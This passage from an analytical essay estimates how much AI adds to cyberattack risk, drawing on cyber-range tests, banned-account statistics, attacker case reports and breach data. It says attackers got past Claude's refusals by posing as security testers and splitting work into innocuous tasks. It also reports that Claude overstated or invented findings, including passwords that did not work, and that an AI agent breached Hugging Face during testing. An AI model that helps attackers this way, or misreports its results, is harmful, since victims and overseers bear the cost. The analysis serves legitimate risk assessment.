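*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. A model with a 78 per cent chance of success on each run would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20, so 12 successes out of 12 do not prove that the model always succeeds. For GPT-6 Astra, the count also leaves out runs that did not finish.

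By comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol almost completed The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Good security was evidently enough to stop that model, but not the next one.

### Who can use these capabilities

AISI switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards for the test. Ordinary users of GPT-6.2 Astra get a version that refuses some requests, so the perfect score shows what the model can do for someone who has special access or has found a way around the safeguards. In September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

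Restrictions of this kind delay wider access. Open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If that gap held, anyone could download a model as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview by about the end of 2026, and one as capable as GPT-6 Astra by spring 2027. Whether it will hold is very uncertain. AISI warns that its earlier comparison of open and closed models does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

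### Defenders who don't respond

Nobody was defending The Last Ones or Cooling Tower. The networks lacked common security tools, and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy was better protected, with software on its machines that automatically blocks suspicious activity, but no person or AI investigated alerts or removed the intruder. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits that AISI reported. Its engineers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work properly in the simulation. The machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

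Zero Energy was supposed to test both getting in from outside and moving around inside, but that last mistake makes its results weaker evidence about getting in. The network also ran entirely on the fictional company's own premises, with no cloud logins and no real users. Attackers got in through software flaws in only 6 per cent of Mandiant's cloud cases, so the results may not apply to a company that keeps its customer files in the cloud.

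The goal was also narrow, since a model only had to obtain the credentials of the administrator who controls the research machines. It did not have to find valuable files, copy them out or avoid being noticed. A model could therefore succeed without causing a breach, which requires data to be disclosed.

The test included no security analysts, so it cannot show what fraction of the attacks a security team would have stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks took a median of 15.4 hours. The median intruder in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for 14 days, so at many companies the attack would be over long before anyone noticed. But a model that has never had to avoid detection may set off far more alarms than a careful criminal. A company with analysts on duty all night would probably stop some of these attacks.

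Some of the omissions make the models look weaker than they are. AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

### What an attack costs

GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, at a median cost of $429 in model usage. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, carried out the same attack at a median cost of $168, which is 61 per cent less. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

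GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so its cost per success is the same as its cost per attempt. For less reliable models, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the probability of success. The Decoder reports that, by AISI's figures, one attempt at a simulated network using 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models. The $85 attempts did not complete the attack on The Last Ones, since Mythos Preview was the first model to do so.

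An attacker can make up for a cheap model's poor reliability by running it many times. For the price of one attempt with Opus, he can make 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each had a 2 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), he would have a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Seventy conspicuous failures at a single company might alert its defenders, but an attacker who spread his attempts across 71 companies would make only one at each.

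AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, though this time was not measured. At an assumed $100 an hour, a professional would cost $2,000. As a rough comparison, using GPT-6.2 Astra on the much harder network cost $168, which would pay for less than two hours of the professional's time. These figures cover only labour.

RAND's agents also beat its volunteers on identical challenges, but that shows only that agents outperform the kind of person who might newly take up hacking, not that they outperform experts. The top scorer in Yu and colleagues' trial was an experienced tester working without AI.

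Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. If agents do the same in real attacks, a company that cleans up only part of a break-in could be cheaper to attack the second time. Mandiant's "prior compromise" cases show that human criminals already use one another's work in this way, so only the saving in time and money would be new.

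### Testing the expensive stages

An attacker's total cost depends mostly on the most expensive stage, which an average test score can hide. Suppose that stealing the hypothetical insurer's customer files costs a criminal $10,000 in labour and that he can sell them for $4,000. He doesn't bother. Two models then become available, each of which cuts the cost of the stages it is good at by 90 per cent:

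| Stage | Without AI | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $200 | $20 | $200 |
| Writing working attack code | $9,000 | $9,000 | $900 |
| Moving through the network | $500 | $50 | $500 |
| Finding and copying the files | $300 | $30 | $300 |
| Total | $10,000 | $9,100 | $1,900 |

Model A helps with three of the four stages and has an average saving of 67.5 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent for model B. But the criminal would still lose $5,100 on the attack with model A, while with model B he would make $2,100 and could repeat the attack against every similar company. He would go from making no attempts to making as many as he has time for, and a percentage increase in the average score would not have predicted that change.

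Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their 2025 framework around this argument. They chose a set of typical attack chains to track over time, drawing on ordinary incident records and on a Google Threat Intelligence Group catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They report seven chains but name six: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service until it fails), interception of communications, SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website) and zero-day attacks.

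They then looked for the stages that have traditionally cost attackers the most and that AI seemed likely to make cheaper, and had 50 challenges made to test them. The last step is to measure how much a model reduces the cost of each stage and combine the reductions into one score, perhaps giving more weight to common attacks. Like any average, that score can hide differences between stages, so the figures for individual stages are probably more useful.

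The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 12 of the 50 challenges. Its results varied a great deal by skill:

| Skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and adapting to defences | 40% |
| Writing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues judged that their model could not carry out a complete attack or help significantly with a serious one. They also argued that other testers were concentrating on exploitation and neglecting evasion, where their model did best. The model had only 30 commands to solve each challenge, and it mostly failed because it mistyped commands or kept trying generic attacks. The scores are now out of date. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the OpenAI models worked for hours, ran experiments to test their ideas and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had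 not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

The method for choosing tests has held up better, though it depends on what Google could see. The catalogue records attempts, many of which may have failed. To judge which attacks were likely, Rodriguez and colleagues relied on how known hacking groups, many of them state-backed, from more than 20 countries had used AI. An ordinary criminal who wants customer records may find different stages of an attack difficult. For someone who buys a working password, the main obstacle could be passing the second login check or finding a buyer for the data.

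### Which breaches the tests cover

The approximate shares of Verizon's breaches worked out earlier show how much of the baseline these tests address:

| How the breach began | Share of breaches | What tests of AI alone cover |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 28% | Finding and using flaws, in all three types of test |
| Credential abuse | 12% | Finding and reusing passwords inside a network, but not buying them |
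| Phishing and pretexting | 19% | Very little, as the simulated networks have no real users |
| Staff error, including misconfiguration | 8% | Finding exposed systems, but not the carelessness that exposes them |
| Privilege misuse | 3% | Almost nothing |
| Something else, or unidentified | 30% | Unknown |

The tests cover only the first row well, so a jump in their scores is direct evidence about how roughly three in ten breaches start. The tests are also relevant to what happens after entry. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in about 35 per cent of all breaches, mostly after getting in some other way. An agent that can take over a simulated network can presumably search for passwords and try them on other machines.

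Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, and that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Models that can find zero-days will evidently also use an exposed password. Those cases are best compared with ordinary scanning software, which could often have found the same password, so the risk added by AI may be small.

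The Coinbase thieves paid support workers to copy records that the workers could already open. None of the puzzles or simulated networks in these tests includes a person who might take a bribe, an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot, or a claims handler who exports his customers' files before resigning. If AI makes such breaches more common, scores on cyber tests could stay flat while the risk rises. It would also be a mistake to apply a success rate from Zero Energy to every breach in the records, including the misdirected emails, because that could overstate the risk.

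### Cryptography and the missing base rate

Some tests reveal a capability that has no counterpart in the records. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used across the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are as old as the methods. The companies say that the public faces no immediate danger and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

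Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected any system in use.

Breach records barely help in estimating the risk from such a discovery, because thieves normally get round encryption by stealing a password or key rather than by breaking the mathematics. If none of Verizon's 22,624 breaches involved broken mathematics, the usual statistical rule would put the true share below about one in 7,500. But that limit applies to a year in which, as far as anyone knows, criminals could not break the mathematics. Expressing uplift as a ratio does not help either, because any multiple of a starting risk of zero is still zero.

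An analyst therefore has to base the estimate on a scenario, using the chance that someone hostile finds the same weakness, the number of systems that still depend on the old cryptography by then, and the value of the exposed data. With an invented harm of $50 billion, a 1 per cent annual chance gives an expected harm of $500 million a year, and a 0.1 per cent chance gives $50 million. Past breaches don't help an analyst choose between those two probabilities. One weakness could expose thousands of organisations at once, so the losses would also arrive together. They could include encrypted data that thieves copied years ago and kept.

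What would have happened without these models is just as uncertain. The weaknesses already existed, so another laboratory or a foreign government might have found them anyway, or may already have. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and both support the US government's call for everyone to move faster. If enough organisations replace the old cryptography before an attacker finds the weaknesses, the AI that discovered them will have reduced the risk.

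## Records and case reports of attackers using AI

AI companies ban customers they catch preparing attacks, and investigators sometimes recover the files of attackers who used AI. Records of these cases show what real attackers ask AI to do, which no laboratory test can. But they have no comparison group, so an analyst estimating marginal risk from them has to judge what the same attackers would have done without AI.

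### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found the accounts. The researchers excluded banned accounts if they knew too little about what the user was doing, and they do not say how many they excluded.

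For each account, they summarised the activity, extracted the techniques described and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
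| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with preparation. The records show what they asked for and some of what Claude produced, but in many cases nobody knows whether the malware worked or anyone used it.

The 6.5 per cent is a share of all 832 accounts, including those of people who never broke into anything, so it doesn't show that AI is little use inside a network. If only one in eight of the account holders got inside a network (an invented figure), that would be 104 people, and the 54 who asked for help with moving through one would be more than half of them. The share may also be low because attackers already had good tools for this stage.

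Skill made little difference to how many techniques people asked about. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru and colleagues report that the least skilled asked about roughly 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. They suggest that five years ago a range of 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced group. That is plausible, but they have no comparable records from five years ago, and a beginner who asks about 16 techniques has not necessarily mastered any of them.

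### How the risk score works

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection, other intelligence about the user |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to provide the harmful help requested, and an interface that can automate actions |
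| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the AI model, not the victim's software. Guru and colleagues had Claude grade the technical skill based on the person's prompts and tools.

The score adds its three parts, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim can score up to 70. Multiplying the parts, as the marginal-risk formula does with its factors, would give that person a zero. Adding makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, but a score of 60 does not mean twice the expected harm of a score of 30. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the scores cannot replace any factor in the marginal-risk formula.

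### Did the accounts become more dangerous?

In the most quoted result, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this 22.6-point rise, since the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points if each half contained about 416 accounts.

Better detection is a more serious possibility, and Guru and colleagues concede that it may have contributed. Even if the attackers had not changed at all, the share would have risen by this much had Anthropic become two and a half times as good at catching the riskier accounts, for example by catching 51 per cent of them instead of 20, and no better at catching the rest. That would be a big improvement, but detection certainly improved to some extent. The company expanded its detection and improved its cyber classifiers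 after finding an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, just after the second half of the study year began, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Closer monitoring would also turn up more evidence about each account's intent and victims, which adds points to the account's score.

The score includes the model's ability to help. If Anthropic released a better model halfway through the year, an attacker who made the same requests as before could get a higher score. The higher score may reflect a real increase in uplift, but it does not show that attackers changed their behaviour.

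Claude's grading of skill seems to matter less. Claude writes much of the code in these sessions, so it could mistake its own work for the user's expertise. But when the researchers removed the skill grade, the ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order. This is better evidence about which accounts rank highest than about the trend, because slightly more generous grading in the second half could push many accounts over the threshold without much changing their order. Recalculating both percentages without the skill grade would test the trend directly, but the published analysis does not include that.

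The cutoff between low and medium also makes the change look larger than it is. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is only a guess, an average increase of six points out of 100 would produce the whole rise.

The techniques are a better check because they depend less on how Anthropic awards points. They changed only modestly, and the median account used 16 in both halves. Searching for accounts inside a compromised system became 8.9 per cent more common and automated copying of stolen data became 6.2 per cent more common, while developing capabilities fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. Attackers probably shifted somewhat towards using AI inside networks, but the score does not justify putting a factor of 1.7 into a risk estimate. Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true,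 but a percentage of a selected sample cannot show it.

### Known techniques and rare ones

Verizon's 2026 report used an earlier version of the same data, covering 793 accounts up to February 2026. The median account sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Phishing was the most common technique for getting in, at 44 per cent, though its share of actual breaches has barely changed.

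Verizon's analysts wanted to know whether AI was helping attackers do unusual things. MITRE lists known malware and hacking tools, along with the techniques each one uses. For each technique in Anthropic's data, the analysts counted how many of these programs already used it, and they called the technique rare if hardly any did.

The median was 55 programs. Techniques with one program or none made up less than 2.5 per cent of the observations. Common techniques included disguising files, and rare ones included tampering with the software that runs before a computer's operating system starts. The analysts concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to automate and scale up attacks that defenders already know how to detect, but said this might be out of date by publication.

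The 55 programs are evidence that AI substitutes for tools that already existed, which would limit the marginal risk. Professionals who wanted malware that disguises itself had many programs to choose from before AI. Beginners may have had fewer options, because a program on MITRE's list could belong to a foreign intelligence service or be too difficult for them to run. New code can also get past security software that would recognise an older program using the same technique. This advantage could matter a lot, since the users of nearly two thirds of the accounts asked for help with disguising files or code.

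The measure considers one technique at a time, so it cannot detect new combinations of familiar techniques. Suppose an intruder logs in with a stolen password, searches for more passwords, moves to another machine and copies a database. Each technique may appear in dozens of known programs. The median would be the same whether a team took three weeks to attack one company or an AI agent attacked 30 companies in parallel. MITRE's catalogue also had no entry for an AI that chooses the next step by itself, so the analysts could not have counted one.

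The espionage campaign of September 2025, for example, used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more, but Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum score of 100. It differed in how much of the attack the AI ran. This score also calls for some caution, because investigators who already regarded the campaign as exceptional helped to award the points.

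### "Under 1 per cent" and 56 per cent

Verizon's report states that less than 1 per cent of the accounts were high or critical risk, a figure that covers nearly the whole period. Anthropic's figure of 56 per cent is not directly comparable because it also includes medium-risk accounts and covers only the second half of the year.

Less than 1 per cent of 793 is at most seven accounts. Even if all seven came from the second half, they would make up less than 2 per cent of it, so at least 54 of the 56 percentage points come from medium-risk accounts. This assumes that the halves were about equal in size, and that the 39 accounts added later and any changes to the score made little difference. Almost the entire increase was therefore from low to medium risk, and it does not show that most of these attackers became highly dangerous.

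The few accounts at the top may still cause most of the harm, because breach losses are so uneven. Percentages of accounts don't show this well, so case reports are more useful.

### Espionage against about 30 organisations

Anthropic attributes the September 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

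The operators chose the targets, then used Claude Code to look for weaknesses, break in, collect passwords, move through the network and sort the stolen data. In the one example that Anthropic describes closely, they got in through a flaw in a public web server. Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to be employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

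Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. People also made the final decisions about which data to take.

This group could probably have broken into at least some of the same organisations without AI. It was well funded, it mostly used free hacking tools, and it seems to have had other teams ready to take over the access it gained. AI mainly increased the number of targets the group could attack at once. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

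The real gain must have been smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Nobody measured how long the same attacks would have taken by hand. The campaign also doesn't show that AI raised the chance of success per target. If "a handful" means five, the group breached about one target in six, but there is no figure for how often it succeeds without AI.

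All of this comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude and did not name the victims. The company has mixed incentives, because the report is embarrassing for it but also advertises Claude's capabilities and ends by recommending AI for defence.

### Weak passwords on 600 devices

In one case, Amazon's security researchers found the attacker's own files. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, that got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices control the traffic into and out of an organisation's network, and their settings include passwords and details of how the network is laid out.

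The attacker or attackers scanned the internet for login pages that should not have been public and tried common passwords where there was no second login check. They exploited no flaw in the devices. In the terms used for breach records, this is credential abuse made easier by misconfiguration.

Scanning software and lists of common passwords existed long before language models, so someone with modest skills could have got into many of these devices without AI, and not all 600 should be counted as marginal. AI probably contributed more after the attacker got in. It wrote scripts in several programming languages to decode the stolen settings, connect to the victims' networks and look for valuable machines, and it drew up attack plans with estimated times and chances of success. In one case the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords,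 and asked how to get further in.

The attacker stole complete databases of staff logins from several organisations. AWS found that in other cases he mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, because the software was patched or the plan did not suit the target machine, and he could not work out why an attack had failed. He then moved on to easier victims. AI similarly helped the novices in RAND's trial get started but rarely got them through the difficult attack chains.

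The insurer in the earlier example could probably have kept the attacker out with a second login check. But some of the harm would have shifted to another company, because he would have spent the time on someone else. A security measure can therefore reduce one organisation's risk considerably while reducing the total risk across all organisations by much less.

AWS knows so much about this case only because the attacker left his plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a public server. A more careful attacker could have done the same thing unnoticed. AWS also has a commercial interest, and its advice to customers lists its own security products. Still, its evidence does not depend on any one AI company's records, and it shows that the attacker used AI from at least two companies.

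### A data-theft gang and its victims' customers

Some of the most serious cases from later in 2026 involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026.

One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that the developers had left there by mistake. He used these, along with access tokens stolen from software developers, to get into the systems of most of his confirmed victims. He did the search with an existing tool, and it didn't require AI. The AI models helped him understand each unfamiliar system once he was inside.

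The attacks were fast. In one, a single stolen developer token led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic notes that this kind of crime existed before AI, so many of the break-ins would probably have happened without it. AI may have a larger effect on the harm from each successful break-in. An affiliate broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. If a person needed a day to find and copy each customer's data, 200 customers would take most of a working year, and someone would probably notice before the end. An AI agent that does it in a few days turns one break-in into 200 breaches. An analyst can record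 this as 200 successes or as one success with 200 times the harm, but not both.

### Rebuilding malware as fast as defenders detect it

Another case in the same report concerns a group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It got in mainly through phishing that abused the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services. It also compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send guests to malicious pages.

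An experienced state espionage service did not need AI to do any of this. More unusually, the group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, to alter and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Each new detection rule normally slows the attacker down. To use invented figures, if rebuilding a tool took one day instead of two weeks, a new rule would protect its users for only a day. Anthropic says only that attackers could outpace defenders this way "at least in theory".

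At a government technology authority in North Africa, the group used stolen login details to take more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. AI helped the group extract and organise the stolen material, but the report gives no indication of how much less it would have taken without AI.

Microsoft had separately published an account of the hotel attacks, so part of this campaign has a second source. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones. They show what is possible, but averaging their results would greatly exaggerate how much AI helps an ordinary attacker.

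Anthropic defines uplift in this report as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. This is the same subtraction as in the marginal-risk formula. However, Anthropic can observe only the harm caused with AI, and has to estimate the harm without it from what such attackers used to do.

### Beginners and very fast attacks

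State groups and established gangs are the attackers most likely to manage without AI, so beginners are a better test of whether AI creates new attackers. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a beginner breached 14 companies by having Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents do most of the work.

If he really could not have done this without AI, his baseline is close to zero and AI added an attacker. All 14 breaches would then count as marginal, unless the companies were so poorly protected that someone else would soon have breached them anyway. He also left serious gaps in his own work, which is presumably part of why anyone knows about him. Beginners who use AI may be easier to catch than professionals, which would make them over-represented in the records.

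Other reports from autumn 2026 are mainly about speed. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case in which AI agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in less than a day, according to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) covers a financially motivated criminal who used a team of agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes an operator with 12 agents who targeted organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

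Speed raises the chance of success only where defenders would have caught a slower attack, and the median intruder in Mandiant's data already had 14 days before being detected. Against other victims, it mainly increases the number of attacks, because the attacker can start on the next company sooner. A criminal who cuts an intrusion from two weeks to one day could in principle attempt 14 times as many, though he would still have to find buyers for the data or negotiate 14 times as many ransoms.

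"Targeted" also does not necessarily mean "breached". The operator with 12 agents may have got into only a few of the organisations he attacked, and counting targets as breaches would inflate the estimate.

A breach can now occur without a criminal. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during OpenAI's security testing.

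### What published cases add up to

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, collects reports of attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. By 17 November 2026 it had 289:

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

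The database rates 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator said the attacker used AI and had evidence for it. Only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Everything known about most of the others comes from one organisation, often one that sells AI or security products.

The totals have more than doubled each year, but they count reports rather than attacks. AI companies and security firms now look harder for AI and have more reason to publish what they find, so some of the growth would have occurred even if attackers had not changed their behaviour. The share in the last column, which rose from 16 per cent of cases in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2026, is a little more informative because a general increase in reporting would not raise it by itself. The rise could still reflect a preference for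 reporting autonomous attacks, which attract more press coverage. The collection also includes frauds that used cloned voices and faked video calls, many of which exposed no data.

Published cases of attackers using AI must be a small share of all such cases. IBM estimates that AI played a part in one in four malicious breaches. If that rate applied to the roughly 20,000 in Verizon's data, about 5,000 of them would have involved AI, but the database has 80 cases for 2025. IBM may be using a looser definition, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than sixtyfold.

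### Who is missing

An AI company can record only what people do with its own models. If someone plans an attack with one company's model and carries it out with another's, each company has a record of only part of the attack, if it has one at all. The FortiGate attacker and the beginner who breached 14 companies both used more than one company's models.

People who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no record with any AI company, and nobody can ban them. Attackers who care about secrecy therefore have the most reason to run models this way. Open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed models on AISI's network test, which is a small drawback for someone who wants privacy. If better safeguards drove attackers from Claude to an open model, the number of accounts that Anthropic bans would eventually fall even though the number of attackers stayed the same.

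A company's records of attackers who used its own models include only those it caught. The Chinese group avoided detection for a while by posing as security testers, and others may have done the same without ever being caught. The records can also miss attackers who use stolen access. ShinyHunters affiliates used an AI key taken from a victim for about three weeks, so their requests would have looked like those of a legitimate customer. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers, because one attacker can open several accounts and someone Anthropic bans can return under another name.

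These omissions bias estimates in different directions. The number of attackers using AI is too low because it leaves out those who run local models. Publishing the most striking cases also makes AI's typical effect look larger than it is. None of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, which are far more capable than the ones these attackers used, so the cases are an outdated guide to what stronger models would add.

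AI companies could estimate how many attackers they miss by comparing their lists of those they caught, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. Suppose one company catches 800 attackers, another catches 600, and 60 people are on both lists. The first company then caught a tenth of the attackers on the second's list. If all attackers used both companies' models, and being caught by one didn't affect the chance of being caught by the other, the first company's 800 would also be about a tenth of all attackers, for a total of about 8,000. Careless attackers are more likely to be on both lists, which would make this estimate too low, while attackers who use only one company's models can't be on both, which would make it too high. The companies already share information about individual threats, but to make this estimate they would have to match identities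 across all their banned accounts.

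## Changes in breach statistics over time

Breach statistics can capture attacks by people who run AI models on their own computers and so leave no record with an AI company. If AI is causing many extra breaches, the totals should eventually reflect them, whichever model the attackers used. The exploitation of software flaws is the obvious category to check. Verizon found that, among breaches not caused by staff errors or misuse, exploitation was the first step in 20 per cent in one edition of its report and 31 per cent in the next, when it overtook credential abuse as the most common way in.

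### What the rise could mean

Exploitation's share can rise because there is more exploitation or because there is less of everything else. Suppose a group of companies had 100 breaches in the first year, 20 of which began with exploitation. Two very different second years both give a share of 31 per cent:

| | First year | Second year, if only exploitation changes | Second year, if only the rest changes |
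|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 20 | 36 | 20 |
| All other breaches | 80 | 80 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 116 | 65 |
| Exploitation's share | 20% | 31% | 31% |

Exploitation breaches rose by 80 per cent in one case and did not change in the other, where the companies became much safer. Anything in between also fits, as do years in which both numbers rose or both fell.

Credential abuse's share fell from 22 to 16 per cent, using the old definitions for both years. If growth in exploitation had been the only change, the share would have fallen only to 19 per cent. This suggests that either credential abuse became less common relative to other kinds of breach, or the mix of cases in the data changed.

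### Causes other than AI

More flaws and slower patching may be a simpler explanation. According to Verizon, the median organisation had to deal with 16 flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days. Multiplying the two gives a crude measure of exposure, which rose from 352 to 688 flaw-days. If break-ins rose in proportion to exposure, they would have nearly doubled without any contribution from AI, which is more than the 80 per cent increase in the example.

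This calculation is rough because multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, and the repair times cover only the flaws that organisations fixed. The list also depends on what attackers do, because a flaw is added when someone exploits it. If AI helped criminals exploit a wider range of flaws, the list would grow, and the extra flaws would look like a cause unrelated to AI.

A much larger dataset from one of Verizon's research partners shows the same trend. It has a record for each flaw on each machine, and the number of records rose by 78 per cent in 2025 although the number of organisations hardly changed. Defenders fixed 30 per cent more flaws in 2025 than in 2024 before the flaws reached the government's list, but the share still open after 28 days rose from 27 to 35 per cent. Verizon's analysts attribute this rise mainly to the volume of flaws.

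AI could be responsible for some of that volume, since security researchers now use it to find flaws that organisations then have to patch. The effect was probably small in 2025 but may not be from 2026, and Verizon advises organisations to prepare for a large number of patches from AI-assisted discovery. Adjusting for the number of flaws could then remove part of the AI effect an analyst is trying to measure.

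Verizon's bulk collection of cases from extortion and espionage campaigns also changed the data, since some of these campaigns depend on a single flaw. Mandiant describes one in which a group used a flaw in Oracle's business software to steal documents, then sent extortion emails to the victims weeks later. If about 2,750 of 20,000 breaches were extra exploitation cases from bulk collection, they would lift exploitation's share from 20 to 31 per cent even if attackers had not changed their behaviour. It would take several large campaigns to produce that many cases, so bulk collection probably explains only part of the rise.

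New contributors and changes in how breaches are coded can also shift the figures. When Verizon's analysts reclassified devices used for remote access, the previous year's share of breaches involving network equipment rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, although the breaches were the same. There is no sign that the figures for exploitation were affected this drastically, but figures can change between editions without any change in the breaches themselves.

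Verizon does not attribute the rise in exploitation to AI. It sees AI mainly as a way to automate familiar techniques, but finds it concerning that 32 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining access involved exploitation, given how fast exploitation was already growing. Its stronger warnings, about AI that finds flaws and turns them into attacks, refer to early 2026, after the data ends. In its methods appendix, Verizon describes the work as exploratory and leaves proof of causation to randomised trials.

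### Phishing as a test

Phishing was the first step in 16 per cent of the breaches Verizon analysed in both years, and that share has barely changed for several years. If attackers' use of AI translated directly into breaches, phishing should have grown most, because it was the most common AI-assisted way of gaining access (44 per cent) among the accounts Anthropic banned.

AI may not be raising the success rate of phishing against organisations. It can help less experienced attackers write fluent English, but the phishing trials also suggested that this may not be enough. Many attackers may also have used AI for emails they would have written anyway.

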